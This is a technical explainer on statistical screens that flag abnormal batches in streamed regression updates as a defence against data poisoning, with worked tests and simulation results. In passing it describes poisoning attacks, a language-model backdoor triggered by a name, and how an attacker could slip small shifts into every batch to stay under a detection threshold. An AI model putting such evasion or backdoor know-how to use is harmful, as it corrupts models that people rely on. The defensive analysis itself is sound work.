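# Sequential tests for abnormal training batches as a screen against data poisoning

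## Streamed model updates and poisoned batches

Many statistical and machine-learning models continue training as new records arrive from clinics, phones, accident reports or chatbot users. The operator adjusts the model each time a group of records, called a batch, comes in. An adjustment that uses only the newest batch, without retraining on all the earlier data, is called a streamed update.

When a model is updated batch by batch, a bad batch can do lasting harm because every later estimate builds on it. Statisticians have therefore built tests that compare each new batch with what the model has learned so far and exclude those that don't fit. They designed these tests mostly with accidents in mind, such as a change of instruments or an unusual group of patients. The same tests might also help against data poisoning, in which someone adds records to the training data to change what the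 model learns. How much they help depends on which poisoned batches they catch. It also depends on what an operator can still check about a batch after the model has learned from it, because many pipelines delete their raw data after each update.

### A pipeline built on crash records

Luo, Zhou and Song (2022), in *Real-Time Regression Analysis of Streaming Clustered Data With Possible Abnormal Data Batches*, set out a complete pipeline of this kind and ran it on a public US database of car crashes. The data cover 18,832 vehicles with 26,330 occupants from 2009 to 2015, in 28 quarterly batches. The model is a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome by giving each contributing factor a coefficient. Here the outcome is a moderate or severe injury, and the factors include the driver's age group, seat belt use, drinking and the speed limit. The first quarter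 serves as the reference, the batch that the operator assumes to be clean. Each later quarter goes through the same steps:

1. The program reads the new records into memory.
2. It fits a single set of coefficients to the new batch and the reference batch together, and computes a number that grows as the two batches disagree.
3. If that number exceeds a preset threshold, the program leaves the model as it was and skips to step 5.
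4. Otherwise it updates the coefficients from the new records and the summary statistics, a few stored totals that stand in for all the earlier quarters.
5. It saves the current coefficients and totals, and releases the batch from memory.

Statisticians call an estimate that needs only the newest batch and the stored totals a renewable estimator. The totals take up the same small space after 28 batches as after 28,000. Accepted and rejected batches are both deleted, so unless the operator saves a copy of a rejected batch, nobody can find out later why it failed. Only the reference batch is kept, because step 2 needs its records every time. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Renewable Online Expectile Regression for Heterogeneous Streaming Data with Abnormal Batches*, avoid storing a reference batch by comparing each new batch with the current estimate. However, a bad batch that passes this check becomes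 part of the estimate used to check the next one.

Luo and colleagues simulated a stream of 10,000 units that included two abnormal batches, generated with a different value of one coefficient. With 50 units per batch, the abnormal batches did little damage. With 400 per batch, they made up 8% of the data, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 3% of the time. Screening with a strict threshold raised that figure to about 96%, but the abnormal batches were not designed to evade the screen.

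### Why operators delete the raw records

Luo and colleagues say old records may be unavailable because of storage, time and privacy constraints. In their test on a simulated stream of a million units in 10,000 batches, a conventional fit to the whole dataset took 781 seconds and the streamed version took 62, with the same average error. Most of the saving came from not reloading old data; the calculation alone took 99 seconds for the conventional fit and 32 for the streamed version. The time saved is a good reason to avoid rereading old records at every update, but it hardly justifies destroying them.

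Privacy rules put more pressure on organisations to delete old data. The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets them keep personal data in a form that identifies people for "no longer than is necessary" for its purpose. The regulation sets no fixed periods, but organisations must dispose of the data once the purpose has ended and nobody needs them, as the Irish Data Protection Commission explains in *How long should personal data be held*. It allows longer storage for research and statistics, with safeguards, so a disease registry may be able to keep records that a company would have to delete. Totals over thousands of people normally identify no one, but attackers can sometimes reconstruct individual records from aggregates, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST.

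Some systems go further and never collect the raw records. In federated learning, each phone computes a model update from its own data and sends only the update to a server, which combines it with updates from other phones. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes how Google trained a next-word model this way for Spanish-language users of its Gboard keyboard, with 6,500 devices in each of 2,000 rounds over six days. The server discards what it receives "as soon as possible". *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports later applications of federated learning to the same keyboard. The operator of such a system has no typed text to inspect, even when a batch arrives.

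### What an attacker may want

Statisticians call a batch abnormal if its data come from different regression parameters than the main model's. This definition doesn't specify a cause, so a poisoned batch may be abnormal, and so may a batch from a hospital that has changed its staff or equipment. Drift, a change in the data over time without an attacker, can produce the same mismatch. Cao and Wang contrast gradual drift with the case their screen is meant for, in which a small number of batches differ abruptly from the rest.

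Some poisoners want to make a model perform so poorly that people stop using it. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers filled spam emails with long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on them began to block legitimate messages. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack availability poisoning and note that ordinary accuracy measurements usually reveal it, because the model gets worse at everything.

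Other attackers want to shift one estimate in a chosen direction while the rest of the model keeps working. Someone with an interest in the crash data, for example, might want to shrink the seat belt coefficient. The closest equivalent in classification is what Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning, which changes the predictions for a few chosen cases. They describe a real incident with a similar aim, in which attackers submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family so that VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, would misclassify that family.

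A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The earliest such attack, from 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. Language models can acquire backdoors too. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used records that were all lists of numbers to train a language model to answer mostly in German when a prompt contained the name Michael. A backdoored model may behave just like a clean one on inputs without the trigger, so testing its accuracy on ordinary data may not reveal the backdoor.

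### Where the attacker stands

How well a screen detects poisoning also depends on how the poisoned records get in. An attacker who controls one source, such as a hospital or data vendor, may supply an entire batch, so that all the tampering is in one place. An attacker with a few accounts among thousands of honest users instead contributes a handful of records to each of many batches. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) models the second case as a small fixed probability that any arriving record is poisoned.

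Streamed updates also allow for a dynamic attacker, who sees how the model responds to each update and chooses the next record accordingly. Most earlier work on guaranteed protection assumed a static attacker, who corrupts part of a dataset once, before training starts. Bose and colleagues give the dynamic attacker the model's whole history. They concede that this may seem unrealistic, but they want a bound on the worst case, and they argue that an outsider can infer a good deal about a model's parameters by querying it. Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences, black-box if the attacker can submit queries but knows little or nothing else, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between.

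Frequent updates give a patient attacker an opening. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after Twitter users had poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in these cases and the VirusTotal one, the attackers made their samples after the model's release and counted on it continuing to learn. Large language models in daily use are now updated frequently too. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a coding model at the company Cursor that learns from its users' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. The company evaluates each new version before release, which tests the updated model but not whether the batch fitted the old one.

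### Testing one batch

A batch test is easiest to understand when the model is just an average. Suppose a laboratory's readings in the reference data have an average of 50 and a standard deviation (the typical distance of a reading from the average) of 10, and each new batch holds 100 readings. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test may reject, is that the new batch comes from a population whose average is also 50.

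Even a clean batch will not average exactly 50. Averages of 100 readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1, which statisticians call the standard error. The test therefore measures how many standard errors separate the batch average x̄ from the reference:

$$z = \frac{\bar{x} - 50}{1}$$

The operator then picks a threshold. At 1.96, in either direction, 5% of clean batches will exceed it by chance, and each of those is a false alarm. At 2.58 the rate falls to 1%. The power of the test is the probability that it flags a batch that really does differ, and it depends on the size of the difference, the size of the batch and the threshold. For this example the chances of a flag are:

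| True average of the batch | 100 readings, 5% false alarms | 100 readings, 1% false alarms | 400 readings, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (clean) | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 50.5 | 8% | 2% | 17% |
| 51 | 17% | 6% | 52% |
| 53 | 85% | 66% | almost 100% |

A regression test does the same for several coefficients at once. In simulations, Luo and colleagues also found that power increased with larger batches and decreased with a stricter threshold. They recommend the 5% level for fast streams, where losing a few good batches does little harm. Passing the test does not prove that a batch is clean, since five out of six batches of 100 would pass even if the true average were 51.

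The example also shows that the screen works well against an attacker who controls one batch, but much less well against one who can alter every batch. Suppose the running average already includes 50 clean batches, or 5,000 readings. Any single batch that passes at the 5% level averages less than 51.96, so it can raise the running average by no more than about 0.04. If an attacker had instead added 10 to just five readings in each of those 50 batches, every batch would have a true average of 50.5, and the test would flag 8% of them, compared with 5% when nothing is wrong. The running average of the accepted batches would end up near 50.4, a shift about ten times as large as a single batch could cause. An attacker who knew the threshold and could see or supply most of the records might shift the average further by bringing every batch to 51.9, which would never set off an alarm.

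### One batch or a sequence of batches

The program tests each batch separately and discards the result once it has decided, so false alarms accumulate. Luo and colleagues tested 27 quarterly batches of crash data at the 1% level and flagged one, from the last quarter of 2010. Leaving it out changed the age-group estimates only marginally. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 27 clean batches would be about 24%, so a single flagged quarter is weak evidence that anything was wrong with it.

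Change-point detection pools evidence across a sequence of batches to decide whether the parameters shifted at some moment and stayed shifted. An operator can discard a single odd batch. But if the world has really changed, a pipeline that compares every new batch to an old reference may reject one after another and leave the model out of date. Updating the model to follow the change is also risky. Vassilev and colleagues mention attack detectors for industrial plants that operators retrain to keep up with drift in the sensor signals. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector later misses the real attack.

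Pooling also exposes an attacker who alters five readings per batch. An operator who recorded the average of every batch on arrival, including rejected batches, would find an overall average of about 50.5 across 5,000 readings. The standard error is now only 0.14, so this average is about 3.5 standard errors from the reference. An operator who kept only the running total of accepted batches would see a shift of about 2.5 standard errors. That is still suspicious, but the operator could not tell from the total when the tampering began or which batches were altered.

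## Updating a regression from summary statistics

An operator can update a running average from two stored numbers, the count and the sum. A regression has several coefficients, so it needs more stored totals. These totals can replace the raw records exactly for the simplest kind of regression, but only approximately for most other kinds.

### An exact update for linear regression

Linear regression predicts a numerical outcome from a weighted sum of covariates, the measured factors such as age or speed. Write the covariates of all the records as a matrix X, with one row per record and a column of ones for the intercept, and the outcomes as a vector y. The least-squares coefficients, which minimise the sum of squared prediction errors, are

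$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The matrix X'X (the prime marks a transpose) contains sums of products of covariates, and X'y contains sums of products of each covariate with the outcome. Both are sums over records, so adding the values from two batches gives the values for the combined data. An operator can store these sums, delete the records, and later compute exactly the coefficients that a fit to all the data would give. Computing the standard errors also requires the number of records, n, and the sum of squared outcomes, y'y.

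Take two batches of three records with one covariate x. The first batch has the (x, y) pairs (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6), and the second has (2, 6), (3, 6) and (4, 9).

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sum of x | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Sum of x² | 5 | 29 | 34 |
| Sum of y | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Sum of xy | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| Sum of y² | 41 | 153 | 194 |
| Fitted intercept | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
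| Fitted slope | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

With intercept a and slope b, the running totals give the equations 6a + 12b = 30 and 12a + 34b = 80, so a = 1 and b = 2. A fit to all six records gives the same line. The totals also give the sum of squared errors, 194 − (1 × 30 + 2 × 80) = 4. Averaging the coefficients fitted to each batch separately would give the right slope here but an intercept of 1.5, because a simple average does not account for where each batch's x values lie.

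Chen, Dong and colleagues (2006), in *Regression cubes with lossless compression and aggregation*, proposed lossless compression for regressions inside large databases. Schifano, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Online Updating of Statistical Inference in the Big Data Setting*, adapted the idea to data streams and let the operator recompute standard errors after every batch. They also showed that the update works when a batch has too little information to fit the regression by itself. For example, a month of crash records with no drunk drivers cannot yield a coefficient for drinking, but the operator can still add its totals to the rest.

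### Why logistic regression needs an approximation

A fitting program finds the best coefficients by setting the score, the gradient of the fitting criterion, to zero. For linear regression the score is X'y − X'Xβ, up to a constant factor. The coefficients β stand outside the sums, so the program can try any value of β without going back to the records. For logistic regression the score is

$$U(\beta)=\sum_i x_i\left\{y_i-\frac{1}{1+e^{-x_i^\top\beta}}\right\}$$

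Here β appears in an exponential with each record's covariates, so each new trial value of β requires another pass through the data. If the covariates take only a few combinations of values, a table of counts is enough to compute the score. Otherwise, no small set of totals is enough to compute it exactly.

Luo and Song (2020), in *Renewable estimation and incremental inference in generalized linear models with streaming data*, replace the lost records with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a known point by a straight line. Suppose a first batch gave the estimate β̂₁. Its score is zero there, and close by it is roughly

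$$U_1(\beta)\approx J_1(\hat\beta_1)\,(\hat\beta_1-\beta)$$

where J₁ is the negative derivative of the score. This matrix measures how sharply the first batch's fit worsens as the coefficients move away from β̂₁, and so how much information the batch holds about each of them. For logistic regression it is the sum of π(1 − π)xx' over the records, where π is the predicted probability.

The same step works for any later batch b. If β̃ denotes a streamed estimate and J̃ the sum of the J matrices so far, the new estimate β̃_b is the value of β that solves

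$$\tilde J_{b-1}\,(\tilde\beta_{b-1}-\beta)+U_b(\beta)=0$$

The first term holds the estimate near its old value, more firmly as data accumulate, and the second draws it towards whatever fits the new batch. The program solves the equation by repeated correction, starting from the old estimate:

$$\beta^{(r+1)}=\beta^{(r)}+\{\tilde J_{b-1}+J_b(\tilde\beta_{b-1})\}^{-1}\{\tilde J_{b-1}(\tilde\beta_{b-1}-\beta^{(r)})+U_b(\beta^{(r)})\}$$

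The algorithm inverts the matrix in the first pair of braces only once per batch. When the corrections become negligible, it adds the new batch's J matrix to the total and discards the batch's records. It carries forward the estimate, the record count, J̃ and, for models that need it, an estimate of the dispersion (the noise level). Multiplying the inverse of J̃ by the dispersion gives the variances, and hence the confidence intervals. In linear regression, J is X'X and the score is linear in the coefficients, so the formula reduces to the exact update.

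A logistic model with only an intercept, which estimates a single percentage, illustrates the size of the error. If 38 of the first 100 records are positive and 42 of the next 100 are, fitting all the data together gives 40% and the streamed update gives 40.01%. If the counts are 30 and 50 instead, the full-data estimate is still 40%, but the update gives 40.4%. The terms dropped from the expansion grow roughly with the square of the distance between the old and new estimates, so the approximation is worst when a batch differs most from earlier ones.

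### From separate fits to a renewed estimate

Earlier methods fitted every batch separately. Xi, Lin and Chen, in *Compression and aggregation for logistic regression analysis in data cubes*, used a first-order approximation to rebuild logistic regressions without the raw data. Lin and Xi (2011), in *Aggregated estimating equation estimation*, extended this approach to estimating equations, which fit a broad family of models by setting some function of the data to zero. They split a large dataset into parts, kept each part's estimate and derivative matrix, and discarded the rest. The combined estimate is an average of the separate estimates, weighted by their matrices.

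Schifano and colleagues turned this average into a running update, the cumulative estimating equation (CEE) estimator. They also proposed a corrected version, the cumulatively updated estimating equation (CUEE) estimator, which expands each batch's score around a combination of past and present estimates instead of the batch's own estimate.

Both methods have trouble with small batches. A logistic fit to 50 or 100 records is slightly biased, and averaging thousands of such fits does not remove the bias. The theory guarantees good results only if the number of batches grows more slowly than the cube root of the batch size. An endless stream of fixed-size batches eventually violates this condition. Jiang and Yu (2022) call the condition a very strong restriction and credit renewable estimation with removing it.

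Luo and Song fit only the first batch by itself. They prove that the gap between their estimate and the full-data estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of records. Sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N, so in a long stream the error from deleting the records becomes negligible by comparison.

Luo and Song's method assumes that records are independent, which is false for people injured in the same car. The crash pipeline of Luo and colleagues therefore uses a quadratic inference function. It stacks several versions of the score, each weighting the links between a car's occupants differently, into one vector g. This gives more equations than coefficients, so no β makes them all zero, and the program instead minimises g'C⁻¹g, where C estimates the variance of g. Because g is not zero at the estimate, the pipeline must carry forward g, its derivative matrix and C. The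 extra equations also provide the test that the pipeline uses to screen batches.

*Renewable estimation in linear expectile regression models with streaming data sets* (Cao, Wang and Hu, 2026), the newest version, models parts of the outcome's distribution other than its average. An expectile generalises the mean by weighting errors above and below the fitted line differently. At the 25% level, for example, a record below the line counts three times as much as one above it. The fit is a weighted least-squares problem, except that the weights depend on where the line is. Cao and colleagues take the weights from the previous estimate and update in a single step. Cao and Wang build their screen for abnormal batches on this update.

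None of these methods needs much storage. For a model with ten coefficients, the amounts are:

| Method | Carried forward after each batch | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | n, X'X, X'y, y'y | 67 |
| Renewable estimation (Luo and Song) | estimate, J̃, dispersion, count | 67 |
| Quadratic inference function (Luo and colleagues), two versions of the score | estimate, g, its derivative matrix, C, dispersion, count | 442 |
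| Expectile regression (Cao and colleagues) | estimate, weighted X'X | 65 |

The matrices grow with the square of the number of coefficients, however, so a model with 2,500 coefficients needs about three million numbers.

### Accuracy and speed

Luo and Song compared the methods on simulated logistic data with five coefficients, in batches of 100 records. Coverage is the proportion of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true value. With a million records in 10,000 batches, they found:

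| Method | Average error | Coverage | Time including data loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to all the data | 0.0019 | 95% | 344 s |
| Renewable estimation | 0.0019 | 95% | 6 s |
| CUEE | 0.0047 | 67% | 57 s |
| CEE | 0.0124 | 0% | 33 s |

The error of the CEE estimator hardly changed between 100,000 and a million records, while its reported standard error fell by two thirds, so its confidence intervals narrowed around a slightly wrong value. When Luo and Song fixed the total at 100,000 records and reduced the batch size from 1,000 to 50, the coverage of CEE's intervals fell from 94% to 12%, while that of renewable estimation stayed at 95%.

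They also tried stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients a little after each record and is the basis of most neural network training. The variant they chose was even faster. It reached 94% coverage on the million records, but only because its standard errors were about eleven times as large.

Here too, most of the time saved comes from not reloading old data. Excluding loading time, the full fit took 7 seconds and the renewable fit took 5. Luo and colleagues tested the quadratic inference function with a linear model on a million clusters of five linked records each. The full and streamed fits had the same average error and 95.5% coverage, but excluding loading time, the streamed fit was slightly slower, at 25 seconds compared with 22. An operator whose data fit in memory would gain little time from streaming a small model. With 1,000 coefficients and 200,000 records, however,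 Luo and Song's streamed calculation took 4 minutes, while the full calculation took 17.

Luo and Song also ran the method on 23,184 real crashes in 84 monthly batches, with fatality as the outcome. The seat belt coefficient was −1.085 when the model was updated batch by batch and −1.080 when it was fitted to all the data at once. No coefficient differed between the two fits by much more than a fifth of its standard error.

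The results for expectile regression are more mixed. In simulations with 100,000 records at the 25% level, Cao and colleagues' method matched the full-data fit on both slopes when the noise was the same for all records. But the mean squared error of the intercept was about five times that of the full-data fit, even in batches of 10,000. When the noise varied with a covariate, the mean squared errors of the slopes were also about a quarter larger. The intercept improved as more batches arrived, and Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the full-data one. Until it does, confidence intervals for the intercept based on that theory are probably too narrow.

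### What one abnormal batch does

All of these results assume homogeneity, meaning that the same coefficients generated every batch. Luo and Song acknowledge in their closing remarks that real streams may violate this assumption. If the batches follow different coefficients, the combined estimate is a mixture that may describe none of them. The method's Taylor expansion also needs successive estimates to be close together, which an abnormal batch can prevent.

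Suppose every batch follows the coefficients β₀ except one, batch τ, which follows β₀ + δ. If the pipeline absorbs it without a check, the estimate moves by about

$$\Big(\sum_j J_j\Big)^{-1}J_\tau\,\delta\;\approx\;\frac{n_\tau}{N}\,\delta$$

The second form holds when the abnormal batch has the same mix of covariates as the others. A batch with 4% of the records then moves the estimate 4% of the way towards its own coefficients.

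Luo and colleagues' simulation with two abnormal batches follows this rule. With the screen off, the results at each batch size were:

| Clusters per batch | Share of abnormal data | Average error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0.012 | 93% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.017 | 84% |
| 200 | 4% | 0.029 | 53% |
| 400 | 8% | 0.057 | 3% |

At the larger shares, the error doubles when the share doubles. At 1% and 2%, much of the error is ordinary sampling error. A value of δ around 0.7 reproduces all four errors. The reported standard error rose only from 0.0146 at the smallest share to 0.0148 at the largest, so an operator looking at the output would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Coverage collapsed because a shift of 0.057 is almost four standard errors.

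Later clean data slowly dilute the damage. The shift shrinks as 1/N and the standard error as 1/√N. If clean batches extended the stream in the last row to four times its length, the shift would fall to about 0.014 and the standard error to 0.0074, but coverage would still be only about 50%. If abnormal data keep arriving at a constant rate, the shift does not shrink. Cao and Wang describe an unscreened pipeline accumulating systematic bias in this way.

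The n_τ/N rule suits accidents, in which the abnormal batch usually has ordinary covariates. An attacker can also choose the covariates, and the first form of the equation shows how much this can increase the batch's influence. In linear regression, a record's weight in estimating a slope grows with the square of its distance from the average covariate value. Ten records that are ten times as far from the average as usual carry as much weight as 1,000 ordinary ones, so a very small batch can change the slope substantially. Logistic regression limits this effect because the outcome is binary and a false record's influence grows only in proportion to its distance. In both cases, capping the covariate values that the pipeline accepts would remove much of the attacker's advantage, although the attacker could still choose the most influential values within the permitted range.

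## Testing a new batch against a reference

A screen has to test a batch before the update, because afterwards only a long run of clean data will dilute the damage. The true coefficients behind the old and new data are unknown, so the screen must use the two samples to test whether a single set of coefficients could plausibly have produced both. Luo and colleagues fit one set of coefficients to the combined samples and measure how poorly it fits them. Cao and Wang estimate the coefficients from the first batch alone and measure how poorly those estimates fit the new one.

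The same small example illustrates both tests. A reference batch and a new batch each contain 100 crash records, with an injury in 40 of the reference records and 55 of the new ones. The model is a logistic regression with only an intercept, so its one parameter determines the probability of injury, π.

### Fitting both batches together

If the new batch follows the same coefficients as the reference, some value of β brings the scores of both batches close to zero. Otherwise, any β that suits one batch leaves the other with a large score. Luo and colleagues measure the total misfit as

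$$\Lambda(\beta)=g_1(\beta)^\top C_1(\beta)^{-1}g_1(\beta)+g_t(\beta)^\top C_t(\beta)^{-1}g_t(\beta)$$

Here g₁ and g_t are the stacked scores of the reference batch and the new batch t, and C₁ and C_t are their estimated variances. The program minimizes Λ over β, and the minimum is the test statistic. The method adapts a goodness-of-fit test that the economist Lars Peter Hansen published in 1982.

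In the example, each score is the number of injuries minus the number that π predicts. The best compromise is π = 47.4%, which predicts 7.4 injuries too many for the reference and 7.6 too few for the new batch. Both variances are about 25, so each batch adds a little over 2 to Λ, which comes to 4.5.

When both batches are clean and reasonably large, Λ follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are

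$$\text{rank}(C_1)+\text{rank}(C_t)-p$$

where p is the number of coefficients and each rank counts the independent equations that a batch supplies. The example has 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 degree of freedom. The threshold is 3.84 at the 5% level and 6.63 at the 1% level, so the program would reject this batch at 5% and accept it at 1%.

Luo and colleagues' simulations use five coefficients and two versions of the score, which gives 10 + 10 − 5 = 15 degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 25. Five of the 15 compare the coefficients of the two batches, five check whether the two versions of the score agree within the reference, and five check the same within the new batch. The last ten can expose a batch that no set of coefficients fits, but they just add noise if the batch differs only in its coefficients. By calculation, if the full test catches a shift in the coefficients 40% of the time, a test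 with only the first five degrees of freedom would catch it 61% of the time.

The best β changes with every new batch, so the pipeline keeps the reference records to recompute g₁ and C₁ each time. It could avoid keeping them by storing the first batch's estimate and information matrix, fitting each new batch separately, and comparing the two estimates. Luo and colleagues don't try this. The result should be almost the same for large batches, as the derivation below shows, but small batches may have too little data to fit separately.

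### Checking the score of the new batch

Cao and Wang's test needs no records from the first batch. The program fits that batch once to obtain β̂₁, then calculates the average score ḡ_t of each new batch at β̂₁. In expectile regression, a record's contribution to the score is its covariates multiplied by its prediction error and by the weight for errors on that side of the line. The test statistic is

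$$\Lambda_t=n_t\,\bar g_t(\hat\beta_1)^\top\,\hat C_t^{-1}\,\bar g_t(\hat\beta_1)$$

where n_t is the number of records in the new batch and Ĉ_t is the estimated variance of one record's contribution. The program compares Λ_t with a chi-squared distribution on p degrees of freedom.

Statisticians call this a score test or Lagrange multiplier test. The two standard alternatives, the likelihood ratio test and the Wald test, give equivalent answers in large samples but require a fit to every new batch. Cao and Wang choose the score test because it avoids those fits, which would be slow when small batches arrive in quick succession.

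The version of Cao and Wang's procedure that rejects batches uses β̂₁ as its reference throughout the stream, so a bad batch that passes the test contaminates the model but not the reference for later batches. Another version, which down-weights suspicious batches, compares each batch with the running estimate.

In the injury example, with the logistic score in place of the expectile score, β̂₁ corresponds to π = 40%. The new batch has 15 more injuries than expected at that rate, and the estimated variance is 27, so the statistic is 15²/27 = 8.3. This exceeds even the 1% threshold, although the joint fit gave only 4.5 for the same data. The score test treats the 40% as exact, although it is only an estimate from 100 records.

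### How large a shift the tests can detect

Write I for the information that one record carries about the coefficients, so that a batch of n records has an information matrix of about nI. Near its own best estimate β̂, a batch's misfit grows approximately as n(β − β̂)'I(β − β̂). Adding this term for the two batches and minimising over β gives an average of the two estimates, weighted by batch size. The misfit that remains is

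$$\Lambda\approx\frac{n_1n_t}{n_1+n_t}\,(\hat\beta_t-\hat\beta_1)^\top I\,(\hat\beta_t-\hat\beta_1)$$

plus, for clustered data, the within-batch terms. If the true coefficients of the new batch differ from the reference by δ, the statistic follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which lies further to the right than the ordinary one. The noncentrality, which measures how far a real difference pushes the statistic up, is

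$$\lambda=\frac{n_1n_t}{n_1+n_t}\,\delta^\top I\,\delta$$

If the reference were known exactly, the first factor would be n_t. With two batches of equal size it is n_t/2, so estimating the reference halves the noncentrality. In the laboratory example, a batch of 100 readings with a true average of 53 had an 85% chance of being flagged when the operator knew the reference average exactly. If the reference is itself a sample of 100 readings, the chance drops to 56%. A larger new batch can't fully make up for a small reference, because λ never exceeds n₁δ'Iδ.

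Luo and colleagues write the shift as δ = d/√(n₁ + n_t) and give the noncentrality as d'Id, which equals (n₁ + n_t)δ'Iδ. This is at least four times the value derived here because it omits the factor n₁n_t/(n₁ + n_t)², the reference's share of the records multiplied by the new batch's share, which is at most a quarter. Under both expressions, if the two batches grow in proportion, noncentrality grows in proportion too. But if the reference stays small while the new batch grows, their value keeps growing while the one derived here levels off. Luo and colleagues state that power approaches 100% as the combined size grows, but this requires both batches to grow.

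Simulations in the supplement to the article help to decide between the expressions. Luo and colleagues shifted one of five coefficients by 0.5 or 1.0, with the reference and the new batch the same size:

| Clusters per batch | False alarms at 5% level | Power, shift 0.5, 5% level | Power, shift 0.5, 1% level | Power, shift 1.0, 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0% | 40% | 14% | 95% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 79% | 55% | 100% |
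| 200 | 5.0% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| 400 | 5.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 15 degrees of freedom, 40% power corresponds to a noncentrality of about 9. Doubling the batch size should double the noncentrality to 18, which predicts 77% power, and doubling the batch size again predicts 99%. Simulated power is 79% and 99%, so noncentrality grows in proportion to batch size.

For batches of 50, the simulated power of 40% is much closer to the derived formula's prediction than to the published one's. A rough calculation from the simulation's settings gives each cluster about two units of information on the shifted coefficient. The derived formula then gives a noncentrality of 12 and 57% power, while the published formula gives 50 and more than 99%. The derived formula is exact only for small shifts in large batches, which probably explains why the simulated power is below 57%.

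### False alarms when the reference is an estimate

Unlike Cao and Wang's test, the joint fit allows for uncertainty in the reference, and its false alarm rate stays near the intended 5%. Cao and Wang's theory relies on β̂₁ converging to its true value as the first batch grows, but the size of the new batch also matters.

The effect is easy to derive. The first batch's estimate is wrong by roughly the amount needed to cancel that batch's own random score. Evaluating the new batch at β̂₁ therefore gives, approximately, the new batch's average score at the truth minus the reference's average score at the truth. If one record's contribution has variance C, the variance of this difference is

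$$\frac{C}{n_t}+\frac{C}{n_1}=\frac{C}{n_t}\left(1+\frac{n_t}{n_1}\right)$$

The test allows for the sampling covariance of the new batch, C/n_t, but not that of the reference, C/n₁. On clean data, the statistic is therefore about 1 + n_t/n₁ times a chi-squared variable, or twice one when the batches are equal in size. With four coefficients, the 5% threshold is 9.49, so the program rejects a clean batch of equal size whenever the chi-squared variable exceeds half of that, 4.74, which happens 31% of the time.

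The table shows how both tests depend on the size of the reference. The middle column uses the laboratory example, and the last column uses four coefficients. All figures are calculations at a nominal 5% level.

| Size of reference relative to new batch | Joint fit: chance of flagging a true average of 53 | Uncorrected score test: false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 23% | 81% |
| Equal | 56% | 31% |
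| 1.5 times | 64% | 22% |
| 5 times | 78% | 10% |
| 10 times | 82% | 7% |
| Known exactly | 85% | 5% |

Two of these rows match settings that Cao and Wang simulated with a four-coefficient model. In one set of simulations every batch has the same size, and in another the first batch has 300 records and the rest have 200, a ratio of 1.5. If they used a 5% level, their program should have rejected 31% of the clean batches in the first set and 22% in the second.

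The reported results don't show a false-alarm rate anywhere near 31%. In the simplest setting, the share of records that the program kept closely matched the true share of normal records. With a tenth of the batches abnormal, it kept about 90%, whereas a 31% false-alarm rate would have left 62%. The estimates were also about as accurate as those of an "oracle" that knew which batches were abnormal.

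Cao and Wang don't state the level they used in the simulations, and a much stricter one would explain the difference. To hold false alarms at 1% with equal batches, the nominal level would have to be about 1 in 40,000. A test at that level would still catch most of the abnormal batches in this simulation, because they differ so much from the rest, with one coefficient falling from 2 to −0.4. The program may also have used a reference estimate based on more than the first batch. The 31% therefore follows from the published procedure at a 5% level, and nobody has measured it.

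A simple correction is to divide the statistic by 1 + n_t/n₁. In the injury example, this turns 8.3 into 4.2, close to the joint fit's 4.5. The corrected test has the same noncentrality as the joint fit, apart from the extra checks for clustered data, so the operator loses little by deleting the reference records. The correction assumes the two batches have similar covariates and noise. If they don't, the program has to add the reference's uncertainty to the variance explicitly, which requires two more small matrices from the first batch.

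### Does screening protect the estimate?

For the simulated stream with two abnormal batches, the table sets Luo and colleagues' coverage figures without screening beside those at five test levels:

| Level of the test | 50 per batch | 100 per batch | 200 per batch | 400 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 93% | 84% | 53% | 3% |
| 10% | 85% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| 5% | 90% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
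| 1% | 92% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| 0.0005% | 89% | 88% | 89% | 95% |

For batches of 100 or more, any significance level between 0.1% and 5% restores coverage to about 95%. The strictest threshold works only for batches of 400, where the test still has nearly full power. This helps an operator worried about accidents, because the most damaging batches are also the easiest to detect.

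The screened and unscreened runs aren't strictly comparable. With batches of 50 and the strictest threshold, the screen removed only 0.1% of the data, yet the average standard error was 0.0092 with screening and 0.0146 without. The two sets of runs must have differed in some other way. This difference casts little doubt on the main result, since coverage depends on how the errors in each set of runs compare with the standard errors from the same runs.

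With batches of 50, screening made coverage slightly worse at every level. At the 10% level, the estimates varied from run to run about twice as much as their reported standard errors implied. The likely cause is the small reference, because its estimate contains random error and the screen is more likely to accept batches that happen to share it.

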